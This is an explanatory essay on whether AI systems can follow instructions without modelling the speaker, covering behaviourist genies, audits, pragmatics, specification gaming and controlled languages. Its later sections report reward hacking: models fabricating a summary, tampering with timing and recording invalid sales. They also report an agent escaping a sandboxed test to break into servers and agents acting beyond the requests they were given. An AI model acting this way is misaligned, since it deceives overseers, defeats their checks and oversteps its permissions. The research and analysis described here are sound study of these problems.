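# Interpreting instructions without modelling the intent of the person who gives them

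## What does it mean to follow an instruction without modelling the speaker?

To follow an instruction without modelling the speaker is to work out what it requires from its words, its setting and general knowledge of the world, without representing what the speaker believes, wants or intends. "Speaker" here means anyone who gives an instruction, aloud or in writing. Philosophers of language have long argued about how far people can do this with one another. The question also arises in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing harm, because some researchers think a powerful machine would be safer if it knew a great deal about the physical world and very little about minds. Such a machine would still take orders in ordinary language, from people who leave most of what they want unsaid and count on the listener to work it out.

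### Genies, and one that knows little about minds

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted advanced AIs by how they take direction. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, an oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next, and a sovereign acts on its own to pursue objectives that may be long-range. Bostrom thought the difference between a genie and a sovereign was slight. He also said it would be nice if a genie tried to obey its user's intentions rather than the exact words, which would be hard for a genie designed to have little grasp of intentions.

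Arbital was a website where the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and others explained problems in AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people want. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* adds the condition that each order to the genie must be limited enough in scope for the machine to finish with a bounded amount of effort. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a machine with broad abilities at or above the human level.) Such a machine can ask its user about an ambiguous order if it notices the ambiguity, and its designers can limit its abilities to what the tasks need. Explaining to it how to cure cancer without killing patients or causing other side effects also ought to be easier than explaining everything people value. According to the article, building a genie instead of a sovereign might make the problem "insanely difficult" rather than "impossibly difficult".

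Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* defines Yudkowsky's behaviourist genie as a command-following AI, or genie, whose designers have kept it from modelling minds in more detail than some approved class of models allows. The name alludes to B. F. Skinner and the behaviourist psychologists, who studied what people and animals did and avoided talk of what went on inside them. The genie can still use some models of minds. In one possible arrangement described on Arbital, it could even have a more sophisticated model of some of its programmers' intentions, though not one good enough to manipulate them psychologically. This exception suggests Yudkowsky suspected that a command-following machine might need to know something about what its commanders had in mind.

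Why would anyone want such a thing? Yudkowsky's list of dangers that come with a good understanding of minds has four entries.

- Mindcrime. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be a person, with experiences, and the machine could then make it suffer or delete it in the ordinary course of a calculation.
- Deceiving or manipulating the programmers.
- Recursive self-improvement, in which an AI that understands minds, its own included, redesigns itself, and the improved version does the same again.
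- Modelling distant adversarial superintelligences.

The last of these is the strangest. Yudkowsky explained it later in a piece of fiction about how an imaginary civilisation would build a limited AI in a hurry, reposted as *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*. Suppose the machine gives some probability to the idea that hostile aliens built the box it is running in and will punish it unless it shapes its work to suit them. Once it starts working out what they want, they have influence over it, whether or not they exist. The characters' remedy is a flat rule: "The Thing shall not model other minds in predictively-accurate detail". They add that an accurate model of a mind that breaks the safety rules has to break them too, and that something might leak out of the compartment where the machine runs the model. Yet the same text mentions the machine's "(hopefully behavioristic)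 operator models" in passing, so here too the machine has some sort of crude model of the people giving the orders.

The genie in this proposal would still be useful because of the abilities it keeps. It could be superb with material objects, even inventing new technology, and Yudkowsky thought that would be enough for some achievements that would change the course of events.

### The case against modelling people

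Ramana Kumar, a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a broader argument in *Thoughts on Human Models* that does not depend on genies. By "human models" they meant any model a system learns from what people say they want, what they do or what they approve of, as well as any imitation of human thinking. A model of the speaker is one narrow example. They observed that most safety research builds in human models from the start, and they wanted more work on designs without them.

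In Kumar and Garrabrant's main example, an AGI has the job of designing a city's transit system. The engineers are not sure the AGI is safe, so they first run it in isolation on invented city data, and then on odder invented data. The designs look sensible and come with metrics and supporting arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether the engineers should go ahead with the real city depends heavily on whether the system models people. If it does not, a design that looks good to the engineers probably looks good because it is good. If it does, the design may be partly fitted to their approval, and the test rewards approval over quality when the two differ. Kumar and Garrabrant compare a student who learns the material with one who learns past exam papers. As the second student's marks rise, they become a worse measure of how well the student knows the subject.

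Suppose half of a system's designs are good, and auditors pass nine in ten of the good designs and one in twenty of the bad ones. A design that passes is then good with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.025), or about 95 per cent. If the system learns what auditors like, so that six in ten bad designs pass, the probability falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60 per cent, even though the auditors are as careful as before. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as the loss of an independent audit. They use mutual information, which is how much you learn about one thing by knowing another, and say that modelling humans increases the mutual information between a system's outputs and the human judgement meant to check them.

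They concede that leaving out human models does not fully solve this problem. Engineers who repeatedly reject flawed designs and debug the system also select for systems that get past them. But that selection pressure acts only once per round of debugging, whereas a system that models its auditors can apply it continually while it works.

The argument from bugs is that the theory behind an AI might be right and the code wrong. A misprogrammed machine will use whatever information it has in ways nobody planned, so it matters what information it has. A sign error, such as a plus in place of a minus, would make a puzzle-solving machine bad at puzzles, but it could make a machine that represents what people value work towards whatever they would hate most. Security failures pose a similar risk, since an AI that accurately represents and cares about human values gives outsiders something to threaten.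 A system that can predict which mistakes people make and which loopholes they overlook is also, in Kumar and Garrabrant's phrase, "very close to human manipulation in design space".

This last worry was mostly about the future when they wrote, but it has become easier to measure. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment with 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had a median of about 10,000 career conversations behind them. AI shifted attitudes by 5.9 percentage points more than the canvassers did. The experiment was designed to measure ability, and it leaves open whether a system would use that ability on its own user without being asked.

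Two further arguments depend on how human-like the models are. One is mindcrime, mentioned earlier, and the other is that a system trying to predict goal-seeking people may develop goal-seeking parts of its own. Kumar and Garrabrant expect human models to raise that second risk only slightly. Both arguments seem to be weak objections to modest models. For example, a system is unlikely to create a suffering mind by learning that people who say "some" usually mean "not all". The audit argument is harder to dismiss, because it needs no unusual assumptions and applies to any system with information about what its checkers like to see.

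### What the machine would lose

Arbital calls the restriction "very severe" and grants that it would block obvious ways of finding out what people value, even when the machine only has to carry out commands. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, went further in the comments, saying it would be shocking if people accepted so large a loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. He also doubted the safety benefit. If a system is nearly under control and causes trouble only when it thinks about people, he would take that as a sign of a deep problem that would cause trouble sooner or later anyway.

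In a separate exchange on Arbital about genies in general, Christiano said he did not believe a machine could carry out instructions unless it could also predict its user well. To follow an instruction to do no harm, for example, it would have to predict what the user would count as harm. Yudkowsky replied that a cautious genie, one that tries to affect little beyond the task, could make a burrito on request without being able to predict what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society, or whether making it was truly the right thing to do. He thought this was plausibly a lot easier than predicting human beings fully, "though still not easy".

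Both seem partly right. A burrito is a familiar object, and a machine can learn what one is from examples without knowing much about the customer. But somebody who asks for a burrito usually wants one, wants it now, and would be annoyed to get it frozen. Those expectations are also about people, and Yudkowsky does not explain in his reply where a genie would get them. Christiano did not think the predictions had to be good in every area. He wrote in the same exchange that very weak models of human behaviour would be enough to avoid most of the really bad failures. So the two may disagree less than it seems, and much depends on how crude a model can be and still be useful.

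Kumar and Garrabrant also acknowledge the difficulty. When people write out a task explicitly, they tend to leave out things they care about. That is one reason designers move towards indirect instructions, such as "do what I mean", and leave the machine to work out the details. Without human models, either a human or another system that does not model humans would have to turn each useful task into a precise one that makes no reference to people. Kumar and Garrabrant write that it is "currently hard to see how to automate" the step from a vague task to a correct specification without modelling humans. They add that tasks contain information about the people who set them. For example, a transit system is for passengers, and even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever made it up.

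The two halves of the article are in tension, because the model that might let a machine fool its auditors looks much like the model that would let it understand them. How serious this is depends on how much understanding an instruction relies on a model of the speaker, a question that people who study language have worked on for longer.

### What a listener adds to the words

Pragmatics is the part of understanding language that depends on context as well as on words and grammar. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she answers that she has to work. She has told him that she isn't going, though her sentence doesn't mean that. An implicature is something a speaker conveys without saying it, so that the listener has to infer it. The philosopher H. P. Grice, who coined the term, applied it to statements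 and had a theory of how listeners infer implicatures. Commands can convey unsaid things in much the same way, so the term is useful for them too.

Only some of the facts that listeners draw on are about minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatics* (2006) includes facts about the utterance itself (who spoke, when and where) and about social institutions, such as promising or court procedure. It also includes the speaker's intentions, such as whom or what she means to refer to, and the beliefs she shares with her listener. A machine can get the facts about the utterance from a clock and a map, but a strict ban on modelling minds would put the intentions and beliefs out of reach.

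Modelling a speaker's intent takes what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to reason with them. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978 in work on primates. In the standard test for children, a child predicts what someone will do based on a belief the child knows to be false. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) adopts two conditions for a genuine test. The task must require a person to separate someone else's mental state from their own knowledge of the world, and it must rule out simpler routes to the right answer, such as learned association. The second condition matters for instructions because a listener who has reasoned about the speaker's mind can look the same from the outside as one who has only learned what people usually want when they use those words.

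Today's language models learn from enormous quantities of human writing, so they start out very different from the behaviourist genie. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they match people on static theory-of-mind tests, but the links between how they represent beliefs and how they plan actions are brittle. To make a mind-blind machine, a designer would have to remove the ability to model minds from such a system or build a different one.

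### Emptying a shed

Suppose a woman tells her household machine on a Monday, "Empty the shed by Friday", and goes out. The shed in the garden holds a lawnmower, some tins of paint and a box of old photographs. It also has shelves on the walls and a heavy workbench in the middle of the floor.

The literal reading is what the words require by vocabulary and grammar alone, without context. Strictly, this doesn't even establish which shed or which Friday is meant, but we can assume the machine knows both. The shed must then contain nothing by Friday. The instruction doesn't specify how to remove the contents or what to do with them, so burning them on the lawn or taking them all to the tip would satisfy it. It also doesn't specify whether the shelves count as contents or as part of the shed.

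The ordinary reading of an instruction is what a typical competent reader would take it to mean, given the same words and setting. Such a reader carries out the mower, the paint and the photographs and puts them somewhere dry. They also move the workbench out, despite the effort, but leave the shelves up. Nobody has said that the photographs matter, but hardly anyone would need to be told.

The purpose reading interprets the instruction in light of what the task is for. If painters are coming on Friday to do the inside walls, a machine with this information would take down the shelves, which would stay up on the ordinary reading, because the painters need the walls clear. It could probably leave the workbench in the middle of the room with a sheet over it, although the ordinary reading would require moving it.

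The woman also has a garage, which she has called "the shed" for years. The speaker's meaning is what this particular person meant by the words on this occasion, and she meant the garage, which is where the painters are going. A machine following any of the three earlier readings therefore empties the wrong building. The one that did the most to serve the purpose has also taken the shelves off the walls of a shed that nobody was going to paint. It might have avoided the mistake if the painters' booking had said "garage", so knowing the purpose can sometimes substitute for knowing the person, depending on what information the machine finds.

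With most everyday orders the four readings lead to the same action, and nobody notices that there are four.

### Three grades of modelling

The readings correspond only roughly to different amounts of mind-reading, from none for the literal reading to the most for the speaker's meaning. The phrase "without modelling the speaker" is also ambiguous between at least three conditions.

In the strictest sense, following an instruction without modelling the speaker means having no model of speakers at all. The machine has a dictionary, a grammar, a calendar and whatever it knows about sheds, lawnmowers and wet paint. These are enough to work out an instruction's literal meaning. They might be enough for much of its ordinary meaning if the machine also has a record of what usually counts as emptying a room and treats it as a fact about the world, like the boiling point of water.

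A generic speaker model describes how people in general choose their words and contains no facts about any particular person. A machine with such a model can draw inferences from what a speaker leaves out. If an instruction about someone's belongings doesn't mention burning them, that is evidence that the speaker doesn't want them burned, because anyone who wanted something so unusual and hard to undo would have mentioned it. This inference assumes that someone chose the words, and it works equally well for any speaker.

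An individual speaker model is a model of one person's beliefs, goals or habits, which the machine uses to interpret what that person says. It can be as simple as a one-line note that the woman in the shed example says "shed" when she means "garage".

The first two conditions are not clearly distinct. A dictionary already summarises how people talk, which repeats Kumar and Garrabrant's point about traces, and a long enough record of customary readings would be hard to tell from a generic speaker model in use. The purpose reading is also difficult to classify. A booking for Friday is a fact about the world, but it determines what the order is for only if somebody wanted the shed empty because of the booking.

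The limit that defines Yudkowsky's behaviourist genie is on how detailed a model may be, whereas these grades differ in whether there is a model at all and whom it is about. The note about the garage is about one person but contains very little detail. A faithful simulation of human psychology in general would not be about anyone in particular, yet it could be detailed enough to raise every worry on his list. Someone who mainly fears mindcrime therefore has reason to forbid detailed models but little reason to object to the note.

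It is less clear what to forbid to prevent manipulation. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews mixed evidence on persuasion by language models. Messages fitted to a recipient's personality or values can do better than generic ones, and GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. Other large studies found that such tailoring added little to a strong generic prompt. If those studies are right, a machine that knew nothing about its user could still be very persuasive, and forbidding models of individual users would remove only a small part of the danger. The audit problem looks similar, since a system can learn what people generally find convincing without knowing who its auditors are. A generic speaker model is narrower, covering only how people choose words, but it is uncertain whether a machine could learn that without also learning what persuades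 people.

The kind of modelling that is forbidden affects both how well the machine can interpret instructions and how safe it is. If only models of individuals are forbidden, the machine may lose little beyond cases like the garage, but it may also keep most of its power to persuade. If generic models of people are forbidden too, the safety case is stronger, but it is an open question whether the machine can still tell that the photographs should not go on the fire.

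## What goes wrong when an instruction is carried out exactly as worded?

An underspecified instruction leaves out something needed to decide what to do, so many outcomes can satisfy it, and most of them may be unwelcome. Read literally, "Empty the shed by Friday" allows anything that leaves the shed empty by then, including burning its contents on the lawn. The person who gave the instruction would accept only a small share of these outcomes, and you can't tell which ones from the wording alone.

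People choose from such a set by habit, so the gap between wording and intent rarely shows. A capable optimiser is a system that searches widely for whatever does best on some measure. If that measure rewards speed, the optimiser will choose burning over carrying because burning is faster. The measure doesn't include the photographs, so the optimiser will destroy any number of them to save a minute. A weaker machine might never have found the option of burning.

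Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* shows how a precaution can fail in the same way. The essay describes an Outcome Pump, which resets time until events satisfy a function its user has defined. The device has an Emergency Regret Button, and any future in which the user presses it gets a huge negative value. This is meant to steer events away from anything the user would regret. In the story, a flaming beam crushes the user just before they reach the button, and that future scores very well because the button was never pressed.

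Leaving unstated conditions to chance also works badly, even with no optimiser involved. Suppose an order depends on 20 conditions that the speaker didn't mention, and each holds with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that all 20 hold is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. To raise that to 0.95, each condition would need a probability of about 0.997. The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If the conditions always held or failed together, the probability would be 0.95, and if no two could fail at once, it would be zero. Real conditions probably tend to hold or fail together, since a machine that is careful with the paint is likely to be careful with the photographs. But an optimiser can do worse than chance, because meeting unstated conditions takes time or money that could go towards the stated goal.

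Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, measured something similar in 16 AI models, using 205 simulated phone tasks. In one, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. If the assistant only connects the AirPods, each person hears one stereo channel, and one earbud is much louder because of an old setting. The assistant also has to switch to mono, centre the balance and restart the podcast, which pauses when the mono setting changes. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met 72.7 per cent of the criteria on average, but it met all of them in only 48.3 per cent of the tasks. With four criteria per task and independent failures, it would have met all of them in about 28 per cent, so the failures seem to be concentrated in some of the tasks.

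These figures are weak evidence of how often assistants fail in ordinary use. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only tasks that at least one leading model had failed and another had passed, they did not let the models ask questions, and newer models have since come out. Their findings about the causes are more useful here. When models met some criteria and missed others, it was often because they had acted without first checking things like the calendar or the current audio settings. A model can check these facts about a phone without modelling anyone, just as a machine told to delete old documents to free up space can find out which files have no backup. It is harder to say whether it is also just a fact about the world that a missing backup matters.

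### Adding more words

An exchange invented by the computer scientist Terry Winograd and his co-author Fernando Flores suggests that the obvious remedy, spelling everything out, has no natural end. One person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and another says yes. The first person can't see any and asks where it is, and the other replies that it is in the cells of the eggplant.

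Asking for drinking water would exclude the eggplant, but not the ice tray, the bottle that belongs to a lodger, or the jug somebody boiled for the baby. Each added word removes some outcomes and leaves others to argue about. Meaningness' *purpose of meaning*, a chapter of an online book about rationality, argues that separating a chemical sense of "water" from a drinking sense doesn't solve the problem either. In a biochemistry lab, where the questioner wants to store something that moisture would ruin, the eggplant is a helpful warning. To two thirsty people lost in a desert, it is good news. In an ordinary kitchen, someone might say yes because there is some weak lemonade, which they think will do. The right answer depends on what the questioner is trying to get done, and nobody can list in advance all the facts that might bear on that.

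Winograd and Flores (1986), in *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, claimed in general that "our implicit beliefs and assumptions cannot all be made explicit". John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, liked the refrigerator question but did not draw the same conclusion. McCarthy (1986) admitted that some of the book's examples were a problem for the formal methods of the time. He thought treating them properly would require a considerable extension of non-monotonic reasoning, in which a system draws a default conclusion and withdraws it if it learns something new, and perhaps a formal theory of contexts.

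The two positions are partly about different things. No order can include all the background needed to interpret it, but the machine could already have that background, and much of it need not concern the person asking. Language models have picked up a great deal of it from text, without anyone writing it out as rules. *AURA* (2026) reports a test with 100 questions that leave the asker's need unstated, such as asking where X is to learn whether X is available. On a scale from 0 to 1, an agent that answered literally covered 0.223 of the unstated needs. An agent with no separate step for working out intent covered 0.733, and adding the step raised this to 0.804. Most of the improvement therefore came without explicit reasoning about intent, though a language model may well do some of that reasoning anyway.

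### The Genie coefficient

In *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (July 2026), computer security researchers Schneier and Raghavan proposed a measure of how far an AI's actions depart from what its user meant, but did not give a formula. The name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality.

They describe two kinds of failure. In a Dionysus failure, named after the god who granted King Midas his wish, the AI misreads the request. For example, when asked to deal with spam calls, it changes the user's phone number. In a golem failure, the AI gets the right result but does damage along the way, for example by posing as millions of buyers to get one concert ticket. The same task can go wrong in both ways. A simple mistake, such as fetching the wrong quarter's sales figures, counts as neither, and neither does a case where an outsider tricks the AI.

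Golem failures seem the easier kind to prevent in a machine that knows little about minds. A rule against breaking into computers, or a general preference for leaving things as they were, doesn't refer to the speaker. But a machine would seem to need some idea of why people want spam calls to stop in order to avoid changing the phone number.

Schneier and Raghavan count a system as successful if it did what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean, a standard familiar from law, and they think only human judgement can settle whether it did. This test uses the ordinary reading of a request, which can differ from what the speaker meant. If a woman who calls her garage "the shed" asks a machine to empty the shed, the machine would pass by emptying the actual shed, even though she meant the garage.

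Each task in Schneier and Raghavan's benchmark would contain a tempting choice that satisfies the words but that a reasonable person would reject. Some tasks would repeat one request in several settings, with a different right action in each, and others would have no honest solution. The agent would work in a sealed copy of a real system, with real tools that it could misuse. They would score it on its worst behaviour and weight each failure by the harm it would do. They would also run the same model with more and less freedom to act, because they think the behaviour depends on the surrounding software as well as the model. The score would also have to count useful work, because otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by refusing everything or asking endless questions.

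EHO Musings' *The Genie Problem* (2026), a blog post, objects that people have been trying to measure intent since ChatGPT appeared. That seems fair, since Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's tasks, published five months earlier, already had similar hidden requirements. Keeping the copy sealed is also difficult in practice. In the same month as the proposal, an OpenAI model got out of a supposedly isolated hacking test and broke into another company's servers. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, attribute this to the model taking the goal of a high score literally.

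### Understanding without acting on it

Less dramatic cases are common in tests. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something nobody intended. In one, the model had to complete a batch of tasks, including summarizing an article, but the file for that task was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed this, read the scoring code, saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary. In another, a sales assistant could reach its quarterly quota only by recording invalid sales. Every leading model tested gamed the scoring at least some of the time in most of the settings.

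The model satisfied the scoring code, which required much less than the instruction did. This is hardly excessive obedience to the instruction, since an invented summary is not a summary of the article on any reading.

Models seem to game tasks even when they understand what the user wants. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluator METR, describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast piece of code. Its program found the correct answer that the scoring system had already worked out, returned it, and interfered with the timing so that it appeared to take almost no time. METR then asked o3 ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, however, it reliably answered that it had done what the user wanted. On the one task where METR told it not to cheat, the instruction made almost no difference.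 Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that such instructions substantially reduced gaming but did not end it.

Bensinger's *The genie knows but doesn't care* discusses this gap in far more powerful machines. Bensinger was answering people who thought the danger contradicted itself, because a machine too stupid to understand "be friendly" would be too stupid to do much harm, and one that understood it would comply. He replied that a machine might understand exactly what its makers meant and still act on the goal they actually gave it. The makers have to specify that goal before the machine is clever enough to help, and understanding more later gives it no reason to change the goal. A commenter on the essay compares this to a program that controls a tennis racket. The program calculates the ball's path correctly but moves the racket out of the way every time because of one wrong instruction,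 and improving its physics wouldn't fix that.

Bensinger had in mind goals that programmers write down. Language models acquire their tendencies in training, and most of the time they do what their users intend. METR found o3 cheating in only 0.7 per cent of runs on one large set of tasks, but over 43 times as often on another set, where it could see the whole scoring function. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, and found that it raised the rate of gaming by 32 to 170 per cent. So the distinction still applies, but what a model acts on now depends on what its training rewarded.

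Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, tested understanding and action separately. They told models to keep as many gold rings (or other objects) as possible but to comply with the user, who then asked for "some". When asked what the user wanted, all the larger models correctly answered more than one. Yet Llama-3.1-70B handed over a single object in 318 of 480 trials, even when it had 10,000. Other models, including several from the Qwen family, usually gave more. Llama had been told to keep as many objects as it could, so the result shows a model using one person's vague wording to serve somebody else's instruction.

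Children also exploit loopholes in instructions. *Learning Loopholes*, which reports four studies with 733 participants, found that they start at around five or six and expect to get into less trouble for it than for refusing. In *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior*, Murthy, Bridgers and colleagues warn against describing AI in the same terms, because a person who exploits a loophole has understood what the other person meant and chosen a different reading. An optimiser can reach the same outcome without recognising that anyone meant something else.

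Better interpretation would therefore help a machine that burned the photographs because it had no information that they mattered, but not one that had the information and burned them anyway. A behaviourist genie mainly risks lacking information, but a ban on modelling minds would not protect it from having a badly chosen goal, which can do harm without any model of the speaker.

### The case for literal execution

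Some people still prefer a machine that follows their literal wording. Another commenter on Bensinger's essay finds software that tries to "do what you mean" annoying and hard to use, and prefers a simple interface to something with comprehensible mechanics. Winograd came to a similar view, saying in a 2007 interview quoted in Wikiquote's *Terry Winograd* that natural language works well only if the listener is really intelligent, and that other ways of communicating with computers can be more effective because computers aren't. Restricted and formal languages take that idea further.

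The behaviour of recent agents has given the preference some new support. Schneier and Raghavan mention that the Chinese AI company Moonshot warned that its latest model may show "excessive proactiveness" and make unexpected decisions for the user. They also describe how the programmer Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Fable to track down a stray scroll bar. It found the bug, but along the way it opened browsers, wrote a screenshot tool and set up a local web server without being asked.

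However, "literal" has two meanings in this argument. A literal machine might accept any outcome that fits the words, in which case it might burn the shed down to empty it. Or it might take only the steps specified in the instruction, then stop. The second kind is predictable, but only when the instruction specifies steps, as "carry the lawnmower to the garage" does and "empty the shed" does not.

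Checking is also easier, because anyone can see whether a shed is empty, but only the woman can confirm what she meant. Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* ranks machines by how much information they have about what people want. A machine at the bottom has no information about human intentions, so people have to check every side effect of its plan to cure cancer, including whether the patient survives. One level up, the machine has the general information that human health matters, and its plans need fewer rounds of questions. Machines don't have a psychological model of what people prefer until two levels above that.

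The higher levels have a disadvantage compared with the literal machine. Users may stop checking a machine that almost always gets it right when it is right 99 per cent of the time, not 99.999999 per cent. Someone who gives 20 orders a day would see a failure every five days at the first rate and about every 13,700 years at the second. A failure every five days would probably keep most people alert, so the dangerous range may be somewhat above 99 per cent, where failures are months apart.

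The remaining argument is about responsibility. Schneier and Raghavan would hold users accountable for the plain intent of their requests and treat any departure from a request's reasonable meaning as the AI's misbehaviour. A reader of their essay objected that people who choose to use an unreliable tool should answer for whatever it does. A strictly literal machine would leave less to dispute, because whoever worded the order would answer for everything the words allow. That rule is clear, but it would make the woman responsible for the fire.

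## Can a restricted or formal language make interpretation unnecessary?

A machine that interprets instructions literally needs each one to have a single literal reading, but many English sentences have several. One answer is to change the language. Engineers have restricted English until a program can read it by rule, and logicians have notations in which every well-formed statement has exactly one meaning. A machine that takes instructions in such a language doesn't have to infer anything about the speaker, but someone still has to express what the speaker wants in that language.

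### English with fixed rules

A controlled natural language is a restricted form of a language such as English, with fixed rules for vocabulary, grammar and interpretation. In *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages*, Kuhn (2015) found exactly 100 based on English. The earliest, Basic English (1930), had 850 root words. Kuhn scored each language from 1 to 5 for precision, expressiveness, naturalness and simplicity, where precision means how far a reader can get the meaning from the text alone. Ordinary English scores 1 for precision and 5 for expressiveness, while propositional logic, which only joins whole statements with words like "and" and "not", scores 5 for precision and 1 for expressiveness.

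Among the 100 languages, the more precise ones tended to be less natural (a rank correlation of −0.67) and less expressive (−0.66). These correlations are based on Kuhn's own scores for languages people happened to build, so they don't prove the trade-off is unavoidable. However, he thought a language with top marks on all four scales was practically impossible.

Simplified Technical English, which the aerospace industry developed for maintenance manuals, is among the least strict of these languages. ASD, the European trade association that owns it, lists 53 writing rules and about 900 approved words, and aviation authorities in Europe, the United States and China require it in some official directives. Each approved word generally has one meaning. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from STEMG, the group that maintains the standard, "fall" means to move down by gravity and never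 to decrease, and "about" never means "approximately". Kuhn rated the language only 2 for precision because a computer still can't interpret it reliably, though it helps a mechanic who already understands fuel tanks.

The standard also puts more work on the writer, who has to consider what readers need so that they don't have to work out what the writer meant. STEMG says that writers need advanced English, a good technical knowledge of the equipment and the ability to address their readers' needs.

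Attempto Controlled English, from the University of Zurich, is much stricter. It looks like English, but a program translates each sentence into logic, and each sentence has one meaning. In ordinary English, "A customer enters a card with a code" could mean that the customer puts a card into a machine and types in a code, or that the customer puts in a card that has a code stored on it. Attempto's *ACE 6.7 Interpretation Rules* state that, as a general rule, a prepositional phrase modifies the verb and not the noun, so the code goes with the entering. In logical notation, both readings require a customer, a card, a code and an act of entering. They differ only in that the first adds *with(entering, code)* and the second adds *with(card, code)*. A writer who wants the second reading has to write "A customer enters a card that carries a code".

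The program can apply this rule without knowing anything about banks or the writer, but it will also apply it where no human reader would. In *Attempto Controlled English*, Fuchs, Schwertel and Schwitter compared three sentences with the same grammar, in which a driver stops the train "with the smashed head-light", "with great effort" and "with the defect brake". People understand that the headlight belongs to the train and that the effort describes the stopping, but they need more context to interpret the phrase about the brake. Under Attempto's rule, all three phrases describe the stopping, so the first sentence means that the driver uses the smashed headlight to stop the train. Fuchs and his co-authors knew that people rely on context, but they deliberately excluded it because they thought a specification whose meaning depended on context would be even harder to write and read.

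Other rules can surprise a writer in the same way. In Attempto, "A cat is an animal" means only that at least one cat is an animal. In a sentence about a client who enters a red card or a blue card and then a code, a comma before the "and" means that the code is needed with either card. Without the comma, it is needed only with the blue card. A phrase such as "the bank" introduces a new, unidentified thing if it has nothing earlier to refer to. By that rule, a machine told to empty "the shed", with no shed mentioned earlier, could comply by emptying a neighbour's shed.

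All of these sentences look like plain English, so the surprises are hard to spot. The system shows the writer a paraphrase of how it has interpreted each sentence, and someone who studies the paraphrase can catch the mistake. Fuchs and colleagues warn that Attempto, despite its appearance, is a formal language that people have to learn like any other.

The rules also can't supply what a writer leaves out. Fuchs and colleagues used a London Underground notice about the passenger alarm as an example. According to the notice, the driver stops at once if any part of the train is in a station when someone presses the button. "If not", the train goes on to the next stop, where help can be "more easily given". In the Attempto version, if a passenger alerts the driver and no part of the train is in a station, the driver stops at the next one. The original sentence doesn't include the condition about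 the passenger, and no rule of grammar added it. Robert Kowalski, a logician who had rewritten the notice earlier, and then Fuchs and colleagues worked it out because they understood what the notice was for. Their version also changes "more easily given" to a statement that help is available, and it makes passengers pay a penalty for misusing the button but doesn't define misuse.

### Dijkstra's objection

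The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought that a programming language's resemblance to English was itself the problem. *Some Comments on the Aims of MIRFAC*, his letter in reply to a 1963 article, concerns a programming system that used mathematical notation and plain English. Its designer hoped that people who understood a problem but not programming could check the text for mistakes. Dijkstra replied that they would miss the mistakes, because conversation trains people to look for what the other person meant and to overlook nonsense. He granted that a human servant's "disobedience" is useful, since the servant does what his master intended instead of what his master ordered, but this also means that he sometimes does something nobody intended.

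Dijkstra (1979), in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, expected natural language programming to make more work for both the machine and its users. People had assumed that users would do less if the machine did more of the work of understanding, but a change in how two parties communicate can add work for both. He also argued that formal notation is a privilege, because a few simple rules exclude all sorts of nonsense that people can hardly avoid in their native languages. He blamed the stagnation of Greek mathematics on its reliance on words and pictures. He guessed that if computing had begun with only natural language, people would have needed a few thousand years to arrive at a usable formal system.

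Dijkstra suspected that machines programmed in native languages would be as hard to make as to use. People now program in English every day by telling a language model what they want, so the difficulty of making such machines has been overcome. Whether they are hard to use is still an open question, and the answer depends partly on whether people notice their own mistakes more easily in formal notation.

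### The gate and the truck

A formal specification states required behaviour in a logic or programming notation with exact semantics. One common notation is linear temporal logic (LTL), which engineers use to check hardware and software and, increasingly, to specify tasks for robots. LTL treats a system's history as an endless sequence of states, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. In each state, a basic statement such as "the gate is closed" is either true or false. LTL adds a few operators for time.

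- G p means that p is true in every state from now on.
- F p means that p is true in some state, now or later.
- X p means that p is true in the next state.
- p U q, read "p until q", means that q is true at some point and p is true in every state before that.

Suppose someone tells a machine, "Keep the gate closed until the truck arrives." Write c for "the gate is closed" and t for "the truck is here". The obvious translation is c U t, which is true of a history if t is true in some state s_k, with k ≥ 0, and c is true in every earlier state. This is the strong "until". The weak "until", written c W t, is true if either c U t or G c is true.

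Suppose the truck breaks down and never comes, and the gate stays closed for ever. No state contains t, so there is no k, and the machine has violated c U t. But it has satisfied c W t, because the gate is always closed.

The difference matters when a machine has to make its formula true. Under the weak formula, it only has to guard the gate. Under the strong formula, the truck must also arrive, so a machine with a telephone has a reason to call the depot, and a capable optimiser with no other instructions might fetch a truck from somewhere else. A machine that has no influence over trucks cannot guarantee that it will satisfy the strong formula.

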